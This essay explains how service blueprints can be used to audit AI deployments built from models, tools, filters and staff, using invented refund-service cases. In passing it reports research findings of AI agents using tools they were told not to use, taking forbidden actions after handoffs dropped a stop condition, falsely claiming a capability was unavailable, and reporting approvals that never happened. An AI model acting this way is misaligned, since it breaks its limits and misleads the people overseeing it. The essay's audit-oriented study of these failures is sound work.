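# Service blueprinting as a method for auditing AI deployments made of many parts

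## Service blueprints and AI deployments made of many parts

A service blueprint is a diagram that shows the steps of a service in time order, with a row for each group of people or systems that does the work. Lines between the rows separate what the customer sees from the work behind it. G. Lynn Shostack proposed the method in 1982 for marketers who wanted to design services as carefully as engineers design products. Organisations including a trucking company and a baseball club have since used it to improve their services. Many companies now run services in which language models, software tools and human staff pass cases to one another, and cases can go wrong during these handoffs. A blueprint shows who passes what to whom, so it seems useful for auditing such a service.

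A hypothetical retailer's refund service, with invented numbers, uses a chat model to talk with customers. A retrieval tool fetches the current refund rules, and a refund tool pays back up to $100 a case. An output filter checks every outgoing message for personal data and abusive language. Human agents take the cases that the chat model is not allowed to settle, including every refund above $100.

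A customer's $140 coffee machine stops working. The retailer accepts refund requests within 30 days of delivery, and the customer asks on day 29. The chat model calls the retrieval tool and gets back the right rule. The request is in time but the price is over the limit, so the model sends the case to the human agents with the summary its instructions call for: order number, item, price and reason. The queue is long that week, and an agent opens the case on day 31. The agent's screen shows 31 days since delivery, and the staff manual requires agents to refuse any refund once that count passes 30, so the agent refuses. The output filter finds nothing to block in the reply, and the customer gets no refund despite having asked in time.

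Checking the components one at a time reveals nothing obvious to repair. The retrieval tool returned the correct text, the chat model applied it correctly and stayed within its limit, and the refund tool correctly paid nothing without approval. The agent followed the manual. The retailer wrote that manual when customers still telephoned, and agents decided on a request during the same call, so nobody needed a separate record of the request date. The chat log contains that date, but the agent whose decision depended on it never received it.

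### What a deployment consists of

From here on, "deployment" means an AI service in use, including its models, tools, filters, staff and procedures. A component is a part of a deployment that someone can test alone, such as the chat model or the filter. The staff manual and the queue are also part of the deployment, and in the coffee-machine case they mattered as much as any software.

The invented service is simpler than real ones, but its job is realistic. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a paper on the automated grading of AI agents, uses an agent that handles refund requests for an online retailer. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, refund exactly the authorised amount, and escalate when the customer is not eligible.

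*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system that serves real customers. A language model first sorts each message into one of seven kinds and rewrites it as a search query. Two branches then run in parallel. One searches a collection of answered questions, and the other reads permitted fields of context and matches them against business rules. A language model uses the results of both to choose whether to answer, ask the customer to clarify or pass the customer to a person. Ordinary program code limits how often the system may ask for clarification, and further guards check inputs and outputs. In the basic version, a single language model does both the sorting and the choosing, under different prompts, so counting models would understate the number of dependencies between steps.

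Lists of such parts have grown as companies have given models more to do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, starts with the model, its instructions and its memory. It adds planning, tools and protocols (standard formats for communicating with tools and other agents). The May 2026 version also lists controls, such as access limits, guardrails and human approvals, and logging as core components of an agent.

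*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 22 deployed systems whose builders answered the question about models, 59 percent used more than one. Of the 60 systems with an answer about steps, 68 percent ran for at most ten before a person stepped in. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because the sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks and the field changes quickly. The interviews may be more useful. Teams treated the human check as part of the architecture, and most had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, which makes it possible to draw the service as a blueprint.

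### Handoffs, policy layers, escalation and audits

A handoff is a point where work, information or responsibility passes from one component or person to another. The three do not always pass together. In the coffee-machine case, the human agent received all of the work and the responsibility for the decision, but the information was missing one date. Handoffs also occur among AI agents. IMDA describes arrangements in which each agent's output becomes the next one's input, and others in which a supervising agent calls on specialists.

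Some evidence supports focusing on the places between components. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses 22 documented incidents from eight weeks of one AI agent system's operation. The failures that stayed hidden longest were in what the paper calls seams, rather than in complex components. A single system proves little about others, and the paper's seams include more than handoffs in the sense used here, such as the gap between the code in the repository and the code actually running. Still, the refund case fits the same pattern, since a reviewer who concentrated on testing the most sophisticated component would have found nothing wrong.

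A policy layer is any place in a deployment that applies a rule, such as a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), a filter, a tool permission or a staff manual. The refund service applies its 30-day rule in two layers. The chat model compares the delivery date with the request date, while the agent, following the manual, compares the delivery date with today's date. The two checks can give different answers if the agent handles the request after the day it was made.

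Escalation is a handoff in which an AI component passes a case to a person with more authority or judgment. A policy layer usually determines when this happens. In Wu and colleagues' system, the language model can propose that a person take over, but fixed rules about the state of the conversation determine whether one does.

An audit is an examination of a deployment against stated criteria, with recorded evidence and findings. This definition follows ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process. In that standard, audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other verifiable information. Auditors reach findings by comparing this evidence with the criteria, which may be laws, published standards or the organisation's own policies. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems but allows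 other uses if the auditors have the competence the subject needs.

The result of an audit can depend on the criteria chosen. An auditor who checks the coffee-machine case against the staff manual finds that everything conforms, but one who checks it against the rule the retailer published to its customers finds a failure. The evidence for the failure is the trace, the log of one case as it passes through models and tools. The trace alone does not show which dates a human agent needed, so the auditor also wants a picture of the whole service.

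### Shostack's shoeshine

Shostack (1982), in *How to Design a Service*, complained that marketers often planned services from no more than a paragraph of description. A manufacturer has engineering drawings and can take the product apart, but a service exists only while somebody performs it, so she wanted services drawn on paper before anyone performed them.

She borrowed from three older ways to describe a process. Time-and-motion engineers charted each operation and inspection in a factory. Project managers used PERT charts, which show how long each part of a project takes and what it costs. Software designers wrote sequences of instructions with branches. None of these was enough for her purpose; a PERT chart, for instance, leaves out the customer. But she took the basic requirements for a blueprint from them. It has to show time, identify the main functions of the service with all their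 inputs and outputs, and deal with errors and bottlenecks. It also has to state a tolerance, meaning how far the performance may depart from the blueprint before the customer thinks less of it.

Her worked example is a street-corner shoeshine. Four steps run from left to right: the shoeshiner brushes the shoes, applies wax, buffs them and collects the money. The standard time is two minutes, including 45 seconds for buffing. The purchase of supplies, which the service needs but the customer never sees, is drawn below a "line of visibility". The blueprint marks one step, waxing, as likely to go wrong, because the shoeshiner may pick the wrong colour. Shostack calls such a step a fail point. The blueprint also shows the correction, a side loop in which the shoeshiner cleans the shoes before carrying on.

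In Shostack's example, a shoeshine sells for 50 cents and labour costs 9 cents a minute. At the standard two minutes, the total cost is 30 cents and the profit is 20 cents. If the work takes three minutes, profit drops to between 8 and 11 cents, and at four minutes the result is between a 2-cent profit and a 1-cent loss. Customers tolerate five minutes, so the business stops making a profit before they become dissatisfied. Shostack thought this was good because it removes the temptation to work only as fast as customers insist.

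Shostack distinguished delays within the work, such as slow buffing, from delays outside it, such as two minutes in line. Slow buffing costs the shoeshiner money, while the wait in line tries the customer's patience but usually doesn't affect profit. The refund request's two days in the queue were more like the wait in line, because nobody worked slowly. But unlike a shoe waiting to be shined, the request changed during the wait, from one the staff manual allowed to one it did not.

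The blueprint was also a tool for redesign. Shostack suggested that repeating the waxing and buffing would produce a two-coat shine, which might sell for 20 cents more and add a cent to the margin. She saw the finished blueprint as a permanent benchmark for measuring the real service, close to what an auditor would call a criterion. She returned to the shoeshine, with different cost figures, in her 1984 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Designing Services That Deliver*.

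### The five rows and the three lines

The form that most people now learn comes from later work, which Bitner, Ostrom and Morgan (2008), in *Service Blueprinting*, set out with a one-night hotel stay as the example. It has five rows, and three lines divide them. From top to bottom:

| Row or line | What it holds or marks | In the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | Things the customer comes into contact with | Website, lobby, key, bill |
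| Customer actions | Every step the customer takes | Reserve, arrive, check in, sleep, check out |
| *Line of interaction* | Where the customer and the firm deal with each other | The guest gives bags to the bellperson |
| Visible staff actions | What contact staff do in front of the customer | Greet the guest, process the registration |
| *Line of visibility* | The limit of what the customer can see | The bags leave the guest's sight |
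| Invisible staff actions | What contact staff do out of sight, telephone calls included | Make the reservation, take the bags to the room |
| *Line of internal interaction* | Where contact staff depend on the rest of the firm | The front desk uses the registration system |
| Support processes | Work by people and systems with no customer contact | Reservation and registration systems |

Designers draw the customer's row of a blueprint first, which Bitner and colleagues regard as the main difference from an ordinary flowchart. They call each crossing of the line of interaction a moment of truth, when the customer forms an impression of the firm. Everything above the line of visibility is the frontstage (they say "onstage"), and everything below it is the backstage. Vertical links between the rows show which steps rely on which. *Service blueprint*, a guide from the US government digital team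 18F, presents a simpler version that has four rows and counts physical objects such as forms as part of the frontstage.

On a service blueprint, the coffee-machine case would lie mostly below the line of visibility. The customer typed a complaint and two days later read a refusal. The summary, the queue and the counter on the agent's screen were all backstage, so the customer could not have noticed that a date had gone missing. The line falls in much the same place in real deployments. In the system of Wu and colleagues, the customer sees an answer and a few related questions, but not the matched rules or search scores.

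### From poor service to hazards

Everyone who shaped service blueprinting wanted to improve services. One case in Bitner and colleagues concerns houseboat holidays at Lake Powell in Arizona, where too few customers came back. The marketing director of the company that ran the resort drew one blueprint of a good stay and another of the stay her customers actually got. The comparison showed that customers had to work hard on their holiday, shopping for groceries in crowded stores and then hauling everything down a steep embankment to the boat. After the company added services that took over some of this work, complaints fell by half and repeat business rose by 12 percent. The company also renovated the resort and retrained its staff, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the blueprints, and Bitner and colleagues had guided or taught the blueprinting in every case they report. Still,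 the example shows that by a fail point they meant something that annoyed customers enough to keep them away.

Hazards differ from the annoyances that blueprints were meant to find. Safety engineers define a hazard as a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, and they have their own methods for finding hazards, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Bitner and colleagues tell beginners to map the service as it happens most of the time, at least at first. In the invented service, that means a refund of less than $100 and a customer who does not write on day 29 of a busy week. However, Shostack wanted every input and output of every function on the page, so a drawing that met her demand would have had to list what the human agent receives. Her method includes the time axis, the rows and the links between them. Neither she nor Bitner and colleagues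 had reason to ask whether these are enough to find hazards at the handoffs of an AI deployment as well.

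## Drawing a blueprint of an AI deployment and auditing from it

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how a company's own staff could audit an AI system before its launch. The auditors set the scope, map the system and the people around it, collect documents, run tests, and reflect on what they found. A service blueprint fits the mapping stage. It also gives the auditors specific claims to check in the later stages, because each arrow between two rows is a claim about the service.

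The auditor first chooses which types of case to draw and where the service ends. They then draw the customer's actions, followed by rows for everything behind those actions, and then each handoff. Finally, they compare the drawing with evidence, mark the fail points and write the findings.

### Choosing cases and a boundary

An auditor's first blueprint can follow Bitner and colleagues' advice to draw the usual case, but later ones need to cover other cases. *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* (2026) sets out a course in redesigning business processes, in which students start with the "happy path" and then turn to exceptions such as cancellations. When they build the process in software, they also record the fallback paths they had to add in case the AI fails.

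The rules of a service suggest which exceptions to draw. The invented refund service has limits of 30 days and $100, which give four types of case, depending on whether the case is in time and whether it is above $100. The coffee machine case was in time and above $100. A drawing that showed only the order of the steps would not reveal the problem with that type, because it occurs only when the case waits. The auditor therefore needs real durations on Shostack's time axis, from both a normal week and a bad one.

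The blueprint also needs a boundary. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 publications on AI audits that look at how the parts of a system fit together. One team it cites audited a single product of the hiring platform Pymetrics, and thought it just as important to be clear about what the audit left out as what it covered. The boundary for the refund service might include the courier, since the 30 days run from the delivery date the courier reports, and exclude the factory that made the coffee machine. The supplier of the chat model also belongs inside, but as a closed box, because the retailer can often record little more than what it sends, what it gets back and which version it is using.

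Once several types of case have been drawn, it helps to read one row across all of them to see how complicated a single role is, as *Computer Interfaces to Organizations* (2017) recommended. In the refund service, the human agents' row would show that late requests, expensive items and anything else the chat model isn't allowed to settle all reach the same people through the same queue.

### The refund service on paper

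The customer's row comes first, as in any service blueprint, and it should include the time the customer spends waiting. Below it, the auditor gives separate rows to models, tools, policy layers, staff and outside vendors.

The row for policy layers is the biggest departure from the hotel blueprint, which has no place for rules. The auditor enters each rule at the step where a person or component applies it, and in the form they apply it. "30-day limit" is too vague because it leaves out which two dates the rule compares.

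Vendors need their own row because a decision at another company can make a service fail. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. Only about a quarter of the publications in Davis and colleagues' review discuss involving vendors in the audit.

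The coffee-machine case then looks like this. All the details are invented, including the outside supplier that runs the chat model.

| Row | Day 29: request | Day 29: check | Days 29–31: wait | Day 31: decision | Day 31: reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Reports the fault, asks for $140 back | Learns that a person will decide | Waits | Waits | Reads the refusal |
| Chat model, messages | Asks for the order number | Announces the escalation | | | |
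| *Line of visibility* | | | | | |
| Chat model, unseen work | | Looks up the rule, writes the summary | | | |
| Human agents | | | Work on older cases | Open the case, refuse | Write the reply |
| Tools and filter | Filter checks the model's message | Retrieval tool returns the rule | Queue holds the summary | Screen shows 31 days | Filter passes the reply |
| Policy layers | No personal data or abuse: send | Delivery to request, 29 days: allowed. Over $100: escalate | | Delivery to today, 31 days: refuse | No personal data or abuse: send |
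| Outside vendors | Supplier runs the model | Supplier runs the model | | Courier's delivery date feeds the count | |

The refund tool isn't used in this case, so it would appear only on the drawings for smaller refunds. An auditor reading along the policy row can see two different subtractions two days apart. The row is empty during the wait, which means no rule limits how long a case may sit in the queue.

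### A record for every handoff

An arrow shows that something passes from one row to another. In the coffee-machine case, the escalation did take place, so an arrow for it would be correct. The problem was what the summary left out, which the arrow would not show. Each arrow therefore needs a written record with seven entries: what is passed, in what form, what triggers the handoff, who owns it, how the sender knows it arrived, what happens if it is delayed or refused, and what comes back. The auditor might fill in this record for four of the invented service's handoffs as follows.

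| Entry | Chat model to retrieval tool | Chat model to refund tool | Chat model to human agents | Human agent to customer, through the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is passed | Question about the refund rules | Order number, amount | Order number, item, price, reason | Decision and reason |
| Form | Search query | Fixed fields | Short written summary | Written message |
| Trigger | Customer asks for a refund | Request in time, $100 or less | Any case the model may not settle | Agent decides the case |
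| Owner | Software team | Payments team | Nobody until an agent opens it | Customer-service manager |
| Confirmation of receipt | Tool returns text | Tool returns a payment number | Queue accepts the summary; no agent confirms | Filter reports that it sent the message |
| On delay or refusal | One retry, then escalation | Escalation | Nothing; the day count goes on | Blocked message returns to the agent |
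| What comes back | Current rule | Payment number or error | Nothing to the model | Nothing, unless the customer writes again |

The escalation column has the most gaps. Nobody owns the case while it waits, no agent acknowledges it, and a delay triggers no response. These gaps are reasons to mark the step as a fail point before anything goes wrong there.

The missing date is harder to spot, because the entry for what is passed lists all four items that the chat model's instructions call for and so looks complete. To find the gap, the auditor has to ask the software team what the summary contains and ask an agent who receives it what a decision requires. If the agent answers "the item, the price, the reason and whether they asked in time", the auditor can see that the last of these depends on a date that the summary lacks.

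Shostack wanted a blueprint to state a tolerance, and the auditor can calculate one for this handoff. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on day *d* after delivery, with *d* no greater than 30, and the case then waits *w* days. The published rule allows the request, but the agent refuses it if *d* + *w* is greater than 30. A request on day 10 can therefore wait up to 20 days without harm, while one on day 29 can wait only one day. With a queue of *w* days, the agent refuses every escalated request made in the last *w* days of the refund period. A two-day queue means that customers who ask on days 29 and 30 lose their refunds, and a five-day queue adds those who ask on days 26, 27 and 28.

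This arithmetic also helps rank fail points. Raji and colleagues borrowed failure modes and effects analysis from engineering. In this method, a team lists the ways each step could fail and judges how likely and how serious each failure would be. For example, late escalations become more common whenever the queue grows, and they affect only the more expensive items. The drawing alone might make a late escalation and a lost reply look equally serious.

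### Published extensions of the blueprint

Two publications from 2026 add AI to the service blueprint directly. *AI Driven Service Blueprints As a New Methodological Tool* (Ajala and Atariani, 2026) proposes mapping the AI in a service together with the people around it. This workshop position paper offers a conceptual framework rather than an implemented system.

In *AI-Driven Service Blueprints*, an article for software developers, Atariani explains that the added row records the model's inputs, outputs and confidence, and where people oversee it. In the article's example, a user submits a post, a model labels it safe or harmful with a confidence score, and a human moderator reviews posts that have low scores or that users contest. Another row, for governance, logs the decisions and flags patterns such as many complaints about posts the model labelled safe. Atariani has also built an early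 prototype that reads a blueprint in a structured text format and uses a language model to generate questions about it, for instance about steps where an AI decides without human review.

The entries for confidence and oversight suit content moderation, where a confidence score determines whether a person sees the case. They would help less in the coffee machine case. The chat model applied the rule correctly, so there was no reason for its confidence to be low, and a person did review the case. The entry for outputs would help more, but only if someone compared it with the inputs the human agent needed. Atariani's AI row lists inputs and outputs only for the AI, so an auditor should ask the staff to list theirs too.

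Griffel (2026), in *From Service Blueprints to Transformation Blueprints*, adds a diagnostic layer and an orchestration layer to the blueprint of a customer-service team. The article sets out four steps for designers and front-line staff to find tasks to automate, so that AI takes the repetitive questions and people keep the cases that need empathy and judgement. Designers make this choice before the service changes, while an auditor usually arrives after the work has been divided. Front-line staff are the right people to involve at either point, since in the refund service only they knew which dates they used.

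### Checking the drawing against evidence

A first drawing usually reflects what the people who drew it believe about the service. The auditor then notes the evidence for each arrow. Arrows without evidence can stay as dotted lines until somebody finds support for them or removes them.

Documents are the easiest evidence to get. For the refund service, they would include the system prompt, the tools' descriptions and permissions, the filter's settings, the staff manual and the contract with the model's supplier. They show what the retailer intended. Different teams tend to keep them, which is one reason a manual might still contain a rule that made sense when customers telephoned.

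Interviews add what people think happens and why. An auditor learns more by asking about a particular recent case than by asking how escalation works in general, because people tend to answer the general question by repeating the manual. In shadowing, the auditor sits beside staff as they work and can see that the agent's screen shows the 31-day count but no request date. Shadowing covers few cases, though, and people may follow the rules more closely while somebody watches.

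Traces cover far more cases than an auditor could watch, and they record the exact text that passed between components, but someone still has to judge whether that text was good enough. One radiology audit in Davis and colleagues' review called for a radiologist and a data scientist to spend hours together reading every case in which the AI had failed. An experienced agent and an engineer could do the same for escalated refunds, since the engineer would know why the summary has only four items and the agent would know what it is like to decide from them.

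The evidence will sometimes contradict the blueprint, and the auditor should record the difference rather than quietly correct the drawing. *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* describes a course that asks students to record how far the working software matches their design, and which workarounds and extra controls they added to make it run. In an audit, a staff workaround often shows where the official handoff fails to give staff what they need.

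### Building blueprints from traces

If a deployment already logs every step, software might draw at least part of the blueprint. Process mining techniques reconstruct a process diagram from timestamped records. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) applies them to a toy calculator made of three AI agents. One agent broke expressions into steps, another calculated, and a manager was instructed to delegate the work and never use the mathematical tools. The researchers ran the calculator 290 times on the same short formula. The mined diagram showed that the manager used the tools itself in most runs, so a blueprint based on the written instructions would have been wrong about which agents used them.

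The method needs many runs to reveal rare paths. If a path occurs in a share *p* of cases, the chance of missing it in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Fournier and colleagues calculated that more than 298 runs are necessary for a 95 percent chance of seeing a path at least once if it occurs in one run in a hundred. By the same formula, 598 cases are necessary if the path occurs in one case in 200. If the invented retailer escalated 300 refund requests a month, its auditor would want about two months of logs to look for such a path.

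Real agent logs can still produce a diagram of manageable size. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built diagrams from twelve public datasets. They reduced each message in a trace to a label, such as the name of the tool the agent called, and merged all the points reached by the same kind of action. The diagrams had between 7 and 43 states, and the one for retail customer service had 19, few enough to compare with a hand-drawn blueprint. Standard process-mining tools did worse on the same traces, typically producing diagrams that allowed steps in almost any order.

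These diagrams suit Cho and colleagues' purpose, which was to predict an agent's next step and detect failing runs. Their best score for failure prediction on any dataset was 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor could use such predictions to help locate fail points. But the method has to learn from runs already marked as successes or failures, and the retailer's system might well have marked the coffee-machine case as successfully closed.

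A more basic limit is that the labels are too coarse. A summary with the request date and one without it would get the same label, so the mined diagram would look identical before and after the retailer fixed the problem. Cho and colleagues also drop most transitions that occur only once in the data. This keeps the diagram clean, but an auditor should ask for a list of the dropped transitions.

One way to avoid losing content is to keep the text attached to the diagram, as *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) does. Each step in its mined workflow holds the input and output texts of every run. In its example, an access-control system, software sorted the final answers by meaning into one group of 58 and another of 37. Three answers fitted neither group, and the analysis set them aside as negligible. That is reasonable for improving typical performance, but an auditor would read those three first.

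*AgentTrails* (2026) describes another weakness of raw logs, which list events in order but rarely record which step depended on which. If a log shows a rule lookup followed by an escalation, the rule may have caused the escalation, or the model might have escalated anyway. The software in *AgentTrails* tries to reconstruct these dependencies and merges several runs into one graph, because the same task can unfold differently each time.

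For the refund service, a mined diagram would be a good check on the rows for the chat model and the tools. It could show whether the chat model ever skips the rule lookup or escalates twice. It would help much less with the rows for human agents and policy layers, because some of the agents' work leaves no trace and the log would not include the staff manual.

### When a model, prompt or tool changes

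A blueprint describes the deployment as it was when the evidence was collected. How quickly it goes out of date depends on what changes. Fournier and colleagues made two small edits to the specification of their calculator, and each produced a different diagram. They first gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but it kept using some tools. It stopped after they tightened the wording of the task and of the manager's role.

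Swapping the model may change the order of steps less than changing the prompts or tools does. Cho and colleagues built one diagram from the traces of four language models doing the same customer-service tasks, and every model's traces fitted it completely. They concluded that, within those tasks, the tools, tasks and prompts shaped the order of steps more than the choice of model did. An auditor's diagram may therefore still show the right order after a client upgrades its model, but the new model could follow the same path while writing a shorter summary. It makes sense to redraw the arrows after a change of prompt or tool, but after a change of model it may be more urgent to reread what is passed between steps.

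Software developers have a related document, the system card, which describes an AI system's uses, test results and limits. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, complain that most published cards give too little detail about anything except the model and that few keep a record of later failures and repairs. They propose a card with three essential parts. A fairly static "system blueprint" sets out the architecture, data flow, model versions and intended use. A second part lists the hazards the developers have identified and the safeguards against them, and a third records the security and safety problems they have fixed. Software assembles the card each time the developers build a new version, so nobody has to remember to update it.

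Their hypothetical example is a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice when users phrase medical questions as questions about celebrity wellness trends. The engineers change the prompt of a separate safety-checking model and add a line to the chatbot's system prompt. The next version of the card lists both changes, the date and an identifier for the hazard. An earlier entry reports an adjustment to the model's parameters for speed and states that it affected no safety components. A cautious auditor would want some handoffs retested before accepting that claim.

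A system card for the refund service would probably have missed the coffee-machine failure. The build process can read the filter's version, but it has no information about the two-day queue or the manual's instruction that agents count to today's date. The definition of a hazard in Sidhpurwala and colleagues would not have helped either, because it covers unexpected behaviour outside the system's intended scope, and every component here behaved as expected.

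The service blueprint covers the queue and the manual but doesn't update automatically, so it and the card complement each other. An auditor can write a version number beside each component on the blueprint and an edition date beside each manual. When the card records a change to a component, someone re-examines the handoffs on either side of it. Changes to the manual, staffing or opening hours need a separate trigger, because software builds don't record them.

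### Criteria and findings

The obvious first criterion is what the operator has promised. Raji and colleagues had auditors judge a system against the company's own declared principles. For the refund service, the most useful declaration is the published rule that customers have 30 days to ask for a refund. It is specific, customers rely on it, and the retailer can hardly object to being judged by it.

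The law supplies further criteria, though fewer than one might expect for a service like this. Suppose the invented retailer also sold to customers in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

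These dates are later than the original ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the delay to slow preparation of technical standards and national supervision. By October only one of the official standards had appeared, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, so an auditor who wants an official account of adequate human oversight will have to wait.

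The oversight duty probably would not apply to the refund service anyway. The high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring, and refunds for household goods do not resemble any of them. If the retailer let the chat model assess whether customers could pay by instalments, the service would be much closer to credit scoring, and the auditor would have to check the law again. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access the providers need. The auditor could then ask for that agreement when checking the vendor row.

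One duty does apply to an ordinary customer-service chatbot. Its provider must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the transparency rules have generally applied since 2 August 2026 and that, with a limited exception, the July amendments did not change this date. On the blueprint, the evidence that the provider has met this duty would be in the chat model's first message to the customer.

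The auditor can now write up the coffee-machine case. The criterion is the published 30-day rule. The evidence is the trace with the day-29 request, the four-item summary, the page of the manual, the agent's screen and the refusal. The finding is that the retailer refused a request that its own rule allowed, because the escalation left out the request date and the agent followed the manual's instruction to count to the day of the decision.

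A single case does not show how common the problem is, so the auditor looks for others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 18 of the 600 requests escalated in a quarter came in on time but reached an agent after day 30. Agents refused 15 of these. In the other three, an agent went back to the chat log, found the date and paid. The 15 refusals were errors under the published rule, but an auditor who checked against the manual would count the three payments as the errors.

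The finding should also state what would count as a repair. The summary has to include the request date, and the manual has to change too, because it would otherwise still require agents to refuse based on the count on their screens. Someone then has to run a request from day 29 through a two-day queue to see whether the customer gets the money.

Davis and colleagues take three conditions for audits from aerospace: independent outside auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the same level as the faults they are meant to find. Most of the audits they reviewed had no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5 percent of the publications referred to an established standard or certification. Blueprinting makes independence harder in one respect, because auditors need help from the people who run the service to draw it. The retailer's staff can supply and correct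 the arrows, but someone who is responsible for neither the chat model nor the manual should decide which was at fault.

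## Handoffs between models and tools

The coffee-machine case went wrong during the handoff from the chat model to a person. The invented service also has handoffs that involve no person, such as the chat model's calls to the retrieval tool and the refund tool. These are easier to audit because they take seconds and usually leave a log. Even so, information can go missing in them, and an action can happen twice.

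### What passes between models and tools

To use a tool, a model writes the tool's name and its arguments, the values the tool needs, which for a refund might be an order number and an amount. The harness, the software that runs the model and carries its messages, passes the call to the tool and brings back either a result, such as a payment number, or an error code. Some codes identify the problem, such as 429, which means that the caller has sent too many requests. A 500 means only that something went wrong at the other end, possibly after the tool had already done its work. If nothing comes back in time, the harness reports a timeout.

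Models usually communicate with each other in prose. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, one model coordinates the work and another writes the code. Each call to the coding model starts a new conversation and gives it two pieces of free text, a task and its context. Files in the workspace persist between calls, so they can provide information missing from a message if it was saved there.

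*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) follows a tool's output through a system of this kind. The harness turns the output into text and fits it within a length limit before any model reads it. Each model drops older turns from its history. If a model produces a result but doesn't pass it to the component that writes the final answer, that result is lost. These losses are systematic because they depend on how the cutting rule fits the structure of the data. If the retailer's harness kept only the first page of every policy, it would always lose the exceptions at the end. A single arrow on the blueprint from the retrieval tool to the chat model would hide this, so the auditor should write the cutting rule beside the arrow.

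### Information that changes on the way

Most lost context is hard to measure because nobody has a list of what should have arrived. *AppSci-Bench* avoided this problem by tracking the field names that a program had to use, which can be checked in the code. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent), the coordinating model had a required name but never passed it to the coding model. The true figure is probably higher, because *AppSci-Bench* counted a name passed on after the coding model had finished as the coding model's mistake.

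Longer chains of handoffs lose more information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied agents that had to work out rules for themselves and leave notes for their successors. All six models tested lost knowledge in these handoffs, mostly when an agent wrote its summary from an earlier summary instead of from the evidence. Many harnesses shorten long conversations by updating a running summary, which has the same weakness. A blueprint should therefore show what each summary was written from.

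A handoff can also mention a problem without making clear that it must stop the next step. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, ran 1,296 trials of office tasks in which an unresolved problem, such as a missing security approval, had to stop the next step. A reviewing model identified the problem correctly, and a handoff then went to a second model, which chose an action without seeing the full policy. When the handoff stated the stop condition directly, the second model never took a forbidden action. After simulated rounds of compression, 97.2 percent of handoffs had weakened or lost the condition, and the second model took a forbidden action in 31.9 percent of trials. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality.

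These rates are weak evidence about ordinary deployments, because the researchers designed the handoffs to make the condition hard to preserve and had the second model proceed despite mere caveats. The repairs are more informative. Restoring the full condition to a set of damaged handoffs cut forbidden actions from 85.2 percent to zero. Telling the second model to check for authorisation cut them to 1.6 percent but left the handoffs as damaged as before, which a test of outcomes alone would have missed. In the refund service, "identity not verified" is a weaker message than "identity not verified, do not pay", and the handoff record should show which one the model sends.

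### Agents that rely on one another

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and kept their own documents and passwords. The 488 scenarios ranged from legal work to contract negotiation. The researchers sorted the failures into 20 types. They relied heavily on automated tagging, and they make claims about which failures occur, not how often.

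In some of these failures, steps happened in the wrong order. Lead agents routinely submitted the final work before the agents they had asked for help had replied, and this happened more in larger teams. The refund service would fail in the same way if it made a payment before the rule lookup returned. A blueprint shows the intended order, but the auditor also has to check what makes the later step wait. Code that blocks the refund tool until a rule has arrived is better evidence than an instruction to look up the rule first.

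Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no case in which an agent tested another agent's factual claim by fetching a document again or repeating a query. One agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. If no agent challenged a false report like this, the whole team could accept it and stop trying. The only checks were those the system ran automatically, such as comparing two outputs.

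A task can easily be missed when one agent accepts another's claim without checking it. In one negotiation, a specialist agent reported "Approved and filed", but the lead agent found no record of an approval. Suppose the retailer split its chat model in two, one for conversation and one for refunds. The first notes "customer verified" because the customer typed the right email address. The second treats this note as the full identity check and skips its own. Each model relies on the other for the full check, so neither does it. On the blueprint, the owner entry for the identity check should name one model and the record it leaves.

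### The double refund

A customer asks the invented retailer to refund a $45 kettle on day 12. The chat model looks up the rule and calls the refund tool, which pays. The tool's reply gets lost, and the harness reports a timeout. The model treats the timeout as a failed payment and calls the tool again with the same order number and amount. The tool pays again, and this time the reply arrives. The customer receives $90, while the model tells them that their $45 is on its way.

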